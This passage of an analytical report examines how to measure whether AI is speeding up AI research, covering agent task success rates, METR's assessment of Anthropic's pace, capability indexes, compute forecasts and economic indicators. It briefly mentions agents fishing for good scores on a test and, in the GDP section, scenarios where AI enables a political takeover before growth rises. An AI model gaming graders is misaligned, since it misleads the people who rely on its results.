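| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied time horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied time horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon in October is less than a seventh of the 16 hours that METR gave as a minimum for Mythos Preview in the spring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that charts like METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do in practice. He says test designers need tasks with clear right answers, so their tests tend to leave out the messiness of real work. He also says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either extrapolations of METR's chart or the AI 2027 scenario predicted.

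He is right that the two kinds of task give very different levels, and the table also suggests little growth at 80% success. But at 50% success the implied horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's four months. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two groups. The October curve gives an 88% chance of success on a seven-minute task, though, which is close to the 86% that OpenAI had earlier reported for tasks under 15 minutes.

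Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement in both trends may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned which jobs suit agents, which would inflate the trends, or started giving agents harder jobs of the same length, which would hide progress.

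Success rates also varied widely by type of work, and a single time horizon for "research tasks" averages over these differences. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

OpenAI also asked staff where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts are a few people's recollections, but they match the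 outside tests, in which agents did the engineering but struggled with the research.

### From test scores to research speed

The time an agent saves depends on how long its work takes to check as well as on its success rate. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends 45 minutes checking the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent has failed. At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, she needs 3.06 hours on average, so the agent slightly slows her down. At October's 46%, she needs 2.37 hours, a task speedup of 1.27. At 95% the speedup would be 3.3, and at 100% it would be 4. It could go higher only if she spent less time checking, and the fishing for good scores in Epoch AI's test is a reason not to do that.

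This example understates how much agents help in one respect, since she can do other work while they run and may be able to use part of a failed attempt. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with 60% of its staff and the agents is worth as much as the full team without them, the agents provide a researcher uplift of 1/0.6, or 1.67. Giving up 30% of compute implies an uplift of only 1.34 by Greenblatt's formula. Both figures are well below what one might expect from task tests, but they are large for agents that fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when working alone.

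How well a good test score predicts research speed depends on how much of frontier research resembles the test. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, are years apart. If so, agents that excel at well-defined tasks could greatly speed up research while people still supply the ideas. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development consists of such work.

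Task tests are most useful while AI is still learning to do the engineering. Once the best models all score near the maximum, their scores can't show whether the next model will help researchers a little more or much more. By then, the speed of research also depends most on the remaining work, such as choosing problems and judging results. METR can add longer tasks, but if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, tasks ten times as long would keep the test useful for only about 13 more months. Hiring one skilled person for a month-long task would cost about $24,000 at the $150 an hour METR paid in its first developer trial, and METR would need many such attempts to set a reliable baseline.

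AI models still have plenty of room to improve on tests of real work. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Such tests depend on expert graders, who are slow and sometimes disagree, so an outside group can run only a few for each new model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with newer models and more papers. Acceptances for agents' work on questions with no public answer would be stronger evidence of a coming research speedup than another tenfold gain on Anthropic's training code.

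## Measuring the pace of progress and its cause

Surveys, trials and task tests start from researchers' work and estimate how much that work adds to progress. An analyst can also start from progress, by plotting the capability of a company's models over time, fitting a line and checking whether it has become steeper. If it has, the analyst must then work out how much of the acceleration comes from AI's help, which is much harder.

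### One score for each model

A trend over several years needs a scale that covers several generations of models. Single benchmarks don't last that long, because a test that challenges today's models would have been hopeless for those of 2023. Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks. It assumes that each model has one capability score, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, k:

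expected benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50% on it. The constant k sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If k is 0.1, a model whose capability is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above should score 88%. A program finds the values of C, D and k that best fit all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models took both of their tests.

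Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no natural zero, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Differences between scores are more meaningful because each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. A company that gains 15 points a year increases its effective compute about tenfold each year. If its pace rises by a factor of 1.9, it gains 28.5 points a year, and its effective compute grows about 80-fold each year.

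Anthropic's version, the AECI, draws on the company's internal benchmarks and covers its unreleased models, so scores on the two indexes aren't interchangeable. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its own benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. This would look like faster progress only if the inflation grew over time, because constant inflation wouldn't change the slope.

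An analyst can measure acceleration by fitting one slope before a chosen date and another after it, then dividing the second by the first. If the analyst chooses the date after seeing a noisy graph, many straight trends can appear to bend. Epoch AI used a stricter test in its April 2026 study of whether AI capabilities had accelerated. It fitted several kinds of curve, including straight and accelerating ones, and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it.

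### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR measured Anthropic's pace with far more data than outsiders usually have. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute by domain, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees and met often with two researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

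METR's figures describe different things:

| Acceleration | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in AECI since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Results from different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.4 | Result when METR includes other developers' models |
| About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgment of the pace in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |

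The 95% interval accounts for scatter in the scores but not for flaws in the method. METR tested the method by changing the statistics and the benchmarks and by leaving out certain models. 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version still put the pace at around twice the old one. METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence that isn't public. Most of the staff on the project agreed with this judgment, but some disagreed.

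Anthropic published an acceleration of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training these three models in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in a private Anthropic report from August.

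METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Because returns diminish and progress depends on compute, it thinks some other input has probably grown remarkably, and AI labour is the obvious candidate. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but doesn't extend that estimate to late 2025, when it thinks other causes played a large role. According to 80,000 Hours, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

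Some of the published evidence for AI's role is that the line steepened around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. One researcher also told METR that colleagues had found very promising directions entirely because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a better model writes more code no matter what made it better. If Anthropic had improved Claude only by training it on more chips, its AECI score and code output would still have risen together.

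METR's full assessment ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Even an honest judgment could still be wrong, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

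METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and the compute used for experiments. It found none that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this, and its view changed several times as it received more information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Even if nothing prevents progress during that year, the speedup could still have a low ceiling, such as the 3.3-fold limit on software progress when the elasticity between labour and compute is 0.6.

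### What 80% of the acceleration means

An acceleration of 1.9 means that the pace has risen by 0.9 times its old level. If AI caused 80% of that rise, it added 0.72. Adding this to the old pace gives 1.72, which would be the research speedup if nothing else had changed. But other causes added the remaining 0.18, so without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would now be running at 1.18 times its old pace:

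research speedup = 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.61

Dividing the acceleration by proportions instead of amounts gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. METR's 80% is a rough guess that fits either calculation, so it can reasonably be translated into a speedup of 1.6 to 1.7.

The percentage of a speedup attributed to AI is ambiguous when causes multiply. Suppose AI makes research 1.6 times as fast and other improvements make it 1.2 times as fast, for a combined factor of 1.92. AI's share of the increase is 65% if the analyst counts AI first and 78% if the analyst counts it last. The speedup from AI is 1.6 in both cases, so publishing that figure would be clearer than publishing the share.

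The 80% figure is also for October 2026, when AI's contribution had grown, whereas the 1.9 is an average over the preceding year. Using METR's estimate that the pace had doubled by October changes the result little, since 2/1.2 is 1.67. Uncertainty about the acceleration and its cause matters much more, as the table shows.

| Acceleration | Research speedup if AI caused half of it | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
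|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.31 | 1.61 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 3 |

These speedups leave out any help that AI was already giving during the baseline period.

As a rough check, Greenblatt's formulas imply that a speedup of 1.6 to 1.7 in all AI progress requires researcher uplift to have risen by a factor of about 3.3 to 3.5 since the baseline period. In July, Kwa estimated uplift at Anthropic at about 2.5 and thought it could reach 3.5 within the next year or so. For METR's conclusion to hold, uplift must therefore have risen quickly after July or already been higher than Kwa estimated, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the twelvefold gain from the staff polls.

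### One large training run

Toby Ord finds a smaller acceleration in the same scores. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Ord's correction is about half a year of ordinary progress, the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 years' worth in one year. Mythos Preview plausibly accounts for that much. If it brought more than eight months of progress in two, as the title of the Forecasting AI Futures article says, it was at least six months ahead of the trend. At 15 points a year, half a year of progress is 7.5 ECI points, or about 1.7 doublings of effective compute. A training run about three times larger than the trend predicts would therefore be enough to produce the jump. Forecasting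 AI Futures found no reliable estimate of the compute used, but cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than the Opus models.

This can be true even if METR is right about training compute. A company's training compute can grow at a steady long-run rate while one run is well above the trend and later ones fall back towards it. A larger run can also produce gains that look like better software. Epoch AI points out that some algorithmic changes save more compute at larger scales, and that much of the measured efficiency progress might come from scaling up a few of them.

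The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores are the only part of METR's analysis that Anthropic didn't redact, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. 80,000 Hours adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the twofold figure more seriously. These replies defend METR's overall judgment but don't address Ord's point about the scores, and outsiders can't check the redacted evidence.

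Outsiders can follow a counterargument based on the newer models. If Mythos was a one-off jump, later models should have improved at nearly the old pace, and including them should have lowered the estimate. Instead, the estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the public models alone could fit a single step on an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the internal models rule this out. His conclusion is a little too strong for three extra models, which may also have come from unusually large training runs. Recent progress would also look faster than it was if the older models are dated by release and the internal ones by the end of training.

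Reinforcement learning could cause a longer but still temporary acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that METR's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. A company that goes from using 2% of its training compute for reinforcement learning to using 50% has increased that use 25-fold without adding chips, but it can't repeat that increase. METR saw training compute for separate domains, so it could check much better than other outsiders whether this had happened at Anthropic.

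### Catching up with rivals

When METR includes other developers' models, the acceleration falls to 1.4. This matches Ord's figure only by coincidence, since he was correcting for a large training run. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less tuned to the benchmarks than theirs. In either case, Anthropic's early progress would be a poor baseline. If the industry's normal pace was about 36% faster than Anthropic's early pace, recent progress at 1.9 times Anthropic's early pace would be only 1.4 times as fast as the industry's.

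Epoch AI's public series shows no similar acceleration. The series tracks the highest ECI score of any released model, which has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 (150, August 2025) to GPT-6 Astra (167, September 2026), it rose by about 16 points a year, which is slightly faster but far from twice as fast.

The two trends can both be correct. The public series leaves out unreleased models, and a company that starts behind can double its pace without changing the slope of the frontier. The second explanation no longer applies once the company takes the lead. If Anthropic continues to improve at nearly twice its old pace and releases the resulting models, the public frontier will have to become steeper. If the frontier continues to rise at 14 to 16 points a year, either Anthropic has slowed down or it is not releasing its best models.

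The public series had accelerated once before. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, again an acceleration by a factor of 1.9. Reasoning models were arriving at the time, and AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. An acceleration of this size can therefore happen with little help from AI, so the size of the new one is not evidence of its cause.

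The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check the doubts that this comparison raises. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced. His change of mind is some evidence for the result because he was looking for a flaw, but it is easier to confirm from public data that progress sped up than to determine why.

### More compute for experiments

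Faster progress could come from more research compute even if training compute didn't cause it. Anthropic could have kept its final training runs on trend while giving its researchers far more chips for experiments.

Greenblatt's formulas show how much extra research compute this would take. If training compute still contributes as much as before, an acceleration of 1.9 in all AI progress means that software progress is running 2.35 times as fast. Two equal causes would each contribute a factor of √2.35, or 1.53. For research compute to supply one of them, its amount would have to be:

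1.53^(1/0.45) = 2.6 times the old trend

Beyond that point, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration. The threshold is 1.8 times the trend if research depends more on compute (an exponent of 0.7) and about 4.2 times if it depends less (an exponent of 0.3). Only compute growth above the old trend counts, because the growth before October 2025 helped sustain the old pace as ideas got harder to find.

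Anthropic could plausibly have added that much. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, and more revenue pays for more chips. It is unclear whether Anthropic could buy enough chips, or how it divided them between customers and researchers. METR's 80% allows for research compute about 1.5 times the old trend, if no other cause contributed. So whether AI was the main cause or a secondary one could depend on whether research compute was 1.5 or three times its old trend.

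New staff would have a similar effect. METR had records of staff numbers and of who had contributed to particular advances, so it could examine this directly. Compute is harder to separate from AI's help because the two work together. An AI agent that can write 50 experiments in a day is much more useful to a researcher who has the chips to run them.

### Tasks with clear answers

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Companies can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, so models may improve at them faster than at work that requires judgment. AI could widen this gap if staff use it to build thousands of training environments with automatic graders, because the next model should then improve most on similar tasks. The resulting research speedup would be real but narrow, and AECI would overstate how much the speedup had improved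 general ability.

The index can also understate progress. METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Near the top of a benchmark, a large gain in ability may raise the score by only a point or two, and a benchmark made of problems with known answers can't measure whether AI can solve open ones.

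To forecast transformative AI, forecasters need to know whether models are improving as quickly at the parts of research that people still do. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents could do the engineering but gave up on good ideas too early. If the same kind of evaluation showed little improvement over a year in which AECI rose by two years' worth of ordinary progress, that acceleration would be much less relevant to whether AI can take over the whole research process.

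### Figures that would settle the cause

The explanations predict different patterns in later models, and each depends on figures that a company already has or could collect.

| Main cause of the acceleration | What should happen next | Figures that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| One large training run | Growth returns to nearly the old pace | Training compute for each model |
| A shift towards reinforcement learning | Growth slows when its share of compute stops rising | Compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning, reported separately |
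| Catching up | Growth slows to the rivals' pace once the company leads | Scores for several companies' internal models on the same benchmarks |
| More research compute | Growth rises and falls with the supply of chips | Research compute in each quarter |
| Help from AI | Growth stays fast even if staff and chips grow no faster than before | Progress of research teams with and without the newest model |

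Waiting for more benchmark scores would be a slow way to measure the acceleration. If the old pace was 15 points a year, speedups of 1.4 times and 1.9 times would differ by only 3.75 points after six months. That is less than the effect of doubling one model's training compute, so a single unusually large or small training run could hide the difference.

A company could get a clearer answer by measuring its compute multiplier. Every quarter, it could train small models with its current methods and with those of a year earlier, and record how much less compute the new methods need to reach the same result. This would remove the effect of larger training runs, though methods that work best at large scale would need larger tests. The company could compare the gains with its staff numbers and research compute to see how much of the improvement those inputs could explain. If staff lost access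 to the best model for a few weeks because of a fault or a safety pause, the company could also see which work slowed and by how much.

NDTV reports that Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of its pace of progress. The company could include its training compute, research compute and staff numbers as multiples of their October 2025 levels. That would keep the absolute amounts and methods secret but let outsiders check whether compute and staff could account for more than METR's remaining 20%.

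## Compute, general benchmarks and economic figures as rival forecasters

Outsiders can rarely see how fast an AI company's researchers work, but they can follow the growth of computing power, scores on public benchmarks, national economic statistics and what customers pay for AI. Forecasters use all of these as guides to transformative AI. They can be compared with research speedup by how early each indicator moves, how close it is to the cause of transformative AI, how well people can measure it, and how easily someone with an interest in the result could distort it.

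### Forecasting from compute

A compute-based forecast estimates when companies will be able to afford enough computing power to train a transformative model. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which Davidson later extended, first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. Since nobody knew this figure, Cotra used comparisons from biology, called "anchors". One anchor, the lowest, is the roughly 10^24 operations that a brain performs in its first 32 years, assuming it performs 10^15 a second. The highest is the roughly 10^41 operations that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history may together have performed. Other anchors, based on how much training neural networks need, lie in between. Cotra gave each anchor a probability and, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far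 too low.

She then estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement, and how much compute the largest project could buy each year as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the chance that the largest project can afford the required compute by then.

Although the highest anchor is 10^17 times the lowest, exponential growth makes errors in the requirement less serious than that range suggests. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as it has recently, underestimating the requirement by a factor of 1,000 makes the forecast three years too early. If growth slows to a doubling every year, the same mistake makes it ten years too early. Budgets can't keep growing as fast as they have, so errors matter more if the true requirement is very high.

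Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. This steady growth makes compute easy for forecasters to extrapolate. Companies order chips and power long before they use them, so compute can give years of warning. Large data centres are also hard to hide, so outsiders can partly check how much compute a company has, and the company would struggle to fake the total.

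Compute's main weakness as a forecaster is that new methods change how much performance a given amount of it produces. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI had found that extra reinforcement learning after pretraining brought larger gains than more pretraining. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a company that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now cut pretraining to $20 million, keep later training at $2 million, and get the same performance for about 90% less money.

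GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while fivefold annual growth would have made the largest runs about 56 times as large. Some companies trained much larger models, but these didn't clearly outperform the best ones. Epoch AI expects training compute to start growing quickly again, because compute for the later stages of training couldn't keep growing at its recent rate for much more than a year.

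Forecasters also have to choose which compute to count. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so its total development compute probably increased even as its flagship model used less. The boundary of a single training run is also unclear. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, an analyst could reasonably include the large model's training or leave it out.

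Effective compute accounts for better methods, but forecasting it requires predicting how fast methods will improve, which research speedup affects. Any compute forecast therefore includes an assumption about research speedup, even if only that it won't change.

The price of compute may give an earlier signal than its quantity. In spring 2026, Todd observed that the price had usually fallen by about 30% a year but had risen by 30% in the previous four months. An Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run around ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. He argued that if AI workers became as good as people at remote office work, customers would bid the price up towards a typical white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. The price is hard to fake because buyers have to spend money to move it. But a chip shortage would also raise it, and Todd couldn't tell whether the increase was a lasting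 trend or a temporary effect of popular coding agents.

### Tests that last about a year

Benchmarks measure what models can do, so they come closer to what forecasters care about. Their scores are precise and easy to compare, but hard tests now quickly become useless.

In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, of which the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate better models from worse ones. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch AI had published a corrected set of 43 problems as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

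The formula for Epoch AI's capabilities index gives a rough estimate of how long such a test stays useful. A rise from 5% to 97.6% means that k(C − D) increased by about 6.6. The best models gained roughly 17 index points over the same period, so the steepness, k, was about 0.39. At that value, models need only 11 more points to go from 10% to 90%, which takes about nine months at the recent pace. Outside that range the test does little to distinguish good models, because nearly all of them fail nearly every problem or nearly all of them succeed. An index made from many benchmarks lasts longer, but only if its makers keep adding harder tests.

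ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI agents can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation measured the best frontier model at 0.5% when it released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra received two scores on 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from the same model in different harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what information a model receives, what it can store and which tools it can use. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies. The higher score comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the information it can consider at one time.

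An analyst who plots 62.7% will conclude that the test still has room for better models to score higher, while one who plots 99.9% will conclude that it has almost none. The higher score is a better guide to what AI can do in practice, since customers can also use a better harness. But a trend needs the same harness throughout, or improvements in the software around the model will look like improvements in the model.

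Companies can influence their scores in many ways, such as training on similar tasks, choosing a favourable harness, and deciding when to publish. Even without this influence, scores don't capture the messiness of real work, as Cotra points out in Mogensen and Stockton.

### Whether the trend already contains the speedup

A defender of benchmarks can argue that forecasters don't need a separate measure of research speedup. If AI makes research faster, models improve faster, and the trend in their benchmark scores already includes the gain. On this view, measuring the speedup only helps forecasters explain the trend.

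This is correct about progress so far, and forecasters who overlook it can count AI's help twice. Suppose models gain 15 index points a year and AI is already making research 1.3 times as fast. Extrapolating the trend at 15 × 1.3 = 19.5 points a year would be a mistake, because the 15 points already include the speedup from AI.

The cause of past progress affects how much progress follows. Two companies' models might both have gained 20 points on a benchmark last year. At the first, 5 of those points came from AI's help, and that contribution will grow by 5 points each year. At the second, 5 points came from a temporary change in training that will add nothing further. If the other 15 points recur each year at both companies, the first will gain 25 + 30 = 55 points over the next two years and the second will gain 15 + 15 = 30. Extrapolating last year's gain would give 40 for both.

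Todd regards an upward curve in benchmark results as the clearest signal of an acceleration. In spring 2026, he analysed a jump on Anthropic's index, where Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent about six months of progress in two. For AI's help to explain this, it would have had to make progress about three times as fast. Todd estimated that the researcher uplift, about 1.6, would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. Even the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would make progress only 1.75 times as fast by Greenblatt's formulas. Todd therefore thought it more likely that the jump was a fluke, that Anthropic had caught up with its rivals, or that it had used an unusually large training run. Even poor uplift estimates were enough to rule out AI's help as the whole explanation.

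Research speedup should also change before the other indicators do. A researcher who starts working faster today may be contributing to a model that takes three months to train and longer to release. The measure would then lead public benchmark scores by perhaps half a year. This lead is of little use if the measurement error is larger than the change, as it has been in most staff surveys.

### The case against waiting for GDP

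Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020) argues that economic growth may speed up too late to serve as a warning. Faster growth would be an effect of better AI, so he compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

He is most concerned with a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI would cause both this point and the faster growth, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. He gives several reasons why the point of no return could come first:

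- To speed up the whole economy, AI may have to be cheaper than human workers. A single system that costs $1 million a day to run might be enough to give a political faction control.
- New products need testing, factories and customers, which can take longer than a political or military takeover.
- Rival governments might keep their best AI for themselves, so it would never reach the market.
- AI might speed up research so much that far more dangerous systems exist before the first useful ones have spread through the economy.

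Kokotajlo points out that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. Growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and he doesn't claim that GDP must move last, since the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth or years later. He concludes that the connection between the two is too loose for GDP to be a dependable warning.

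The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects more warning. In the slow takeoff he considers likely, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That would mean about 19% growth a year for four years, an obvious change from about 3% today. Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period of around 30% growth in between. They disagree mainly about how long useful but limited AI would have to spread through the economy before much stronger AI arrived. A large research speedup would shorten that period, so GDP would provide less warning.

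Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for people who want to prevent a catastrophe. For someone forecasting transformative AI as an economic change, GDP moves with that change and doesn't necessarily lag behind it.

Ordinary growth today is also only weak evidence that transformative AI is far away. In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, Davidson concludes that economic extrapolation doesn't give a good reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century.

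### Tests for an economic singularity

Some economic statistics might change before growth itself does. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that information technology was about to cause ever-faster growth. His model rests on a standard equation:

growth of output = capital share × (growth in capital's productivity + growth in the amount of capital) + labour share × growth of labour

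Capital here means mainly computers and software. If they can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1), their share of income rises as they improve. Suppose capital's productivity grows by 10% a year and its amount by 5%, while labour stays constant. Output then grows by 6% a year if capital's share is 0.4, and by 12% if it is 0.8. The extra output can also be invested in more capital, which raises growth further. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, with an elasticity of 1.25, growth explodes after about 70 years.

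Nordhaus derived six tests from this model: whether capital easily replaces labour, and whether there is a rise in productivity growth, capital's share of income, the ratio of capital to output, information technology's share of capital, and productivity growth missing from the official accounts. Using data up to about 2015, he found weak support in two, the rising shares of capital in income and of information technology in capital. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year once capital's share of income reaches about 80%. The actual share was around 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, a rate at which it would take about 85 more years to reach 80%. He concluded that the singularity was not near. This extrapolation describes the trend up to then well, but it can't account for a technology that suddenly changes it.

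Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this approach every month. It keeps the tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information technology's share, and adds others, for 12 indicators in all. The lab dropped two of the remaining tests because they are hard to measure. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear whether the ratio would rise or fall. Nordhaus expected it to rise, but the lab thinks each unit of capital would eventually produce ever more output, which would lower the ratio.

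The lab's ratings on 1 July 2026 were as follows.

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share of spending along the supply chain, both for electronics and for the industry where it is highest |

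The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", and even its strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound because of how it assigns them. For each indicator, it simulates what would probably have happened if the old trend had gone flat in 2010. It counts a value in the top 5% of the simulations as strong evidence and one in the rest of the top 20% as mild. An old upward trend can therefore earn a strong rating just by continuing, as happened with both indicators in the top row.

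If all 12 trends had gone flat, about 2.4 of them would be in the top 20% by chance. Six are, which suggests that something is changing. But several of the six measure the growth of software and computing in overlapping ways, so they are far from independent.

Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, could give an early signal because they depend on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated interest rates neutral in its June edition and later changed the rating to mild. The change is hard to interpret because heavy government borrowing can also push rates up.

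The supply-chain measure is closer to the cause. It estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of machines and other capital, and how much goes to workers, counting every supplier. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making more machines without paid labour, which would complete the loop in AI production that Cotra expects to follow automated research. So far, capital's share for electronics has been flat or slightly falling.

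### What economic statistics miss

Spending on AI can raise GDP before AI makes the rest of the economy more productive. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) compares American productivity growth since 2023 with growth in the 2010s. The contribution from giving workers more and better equipment rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, and the contribution from a more skilled workforce rose from 0.2 to 0.4. Growth in total factor productivity, the part that extra inputs don't explain, improved only modestly. Sytsma doesn't claim that AI caused any of these changes, but they are consistent with an investment boom, which a forecaster could mistake for evidence that AI is already transforming the economy.

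Statistics can also understate AI's effect in its early years. Sytsma explains that national accounts record $100 million spent on a factory as an investment, but record much of the same sum as an operating cost if a company spends it on building its own AI model, redesigning its work and retraining its staff. Official productivity growth may therefore look weak while companies prepare, then rise once the preparations increase output, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

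In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) expect conventional statistics to show an AI transformation "only with long lags". Many AI services are free, so their value to users doesn't appear in household consumption figures. In May 2025, only about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's roughly 400 million weekly users paid for the standard subscription. Statisticians also struggle to adjust for quality when a service improves rapidly at the same price.

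Changes in how people work are even harder to detect. Coyle and Poquiz imagine economic tables from when steam engines arrived, which would have shown growing engine purchases and cotton output but not the rise of the factory. Someone would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see that. AI could even reduce measured output while making people better off. If a chatbot gives patients accurate advice that they used to pay for, recorded spending falls even though patients still get the advice.

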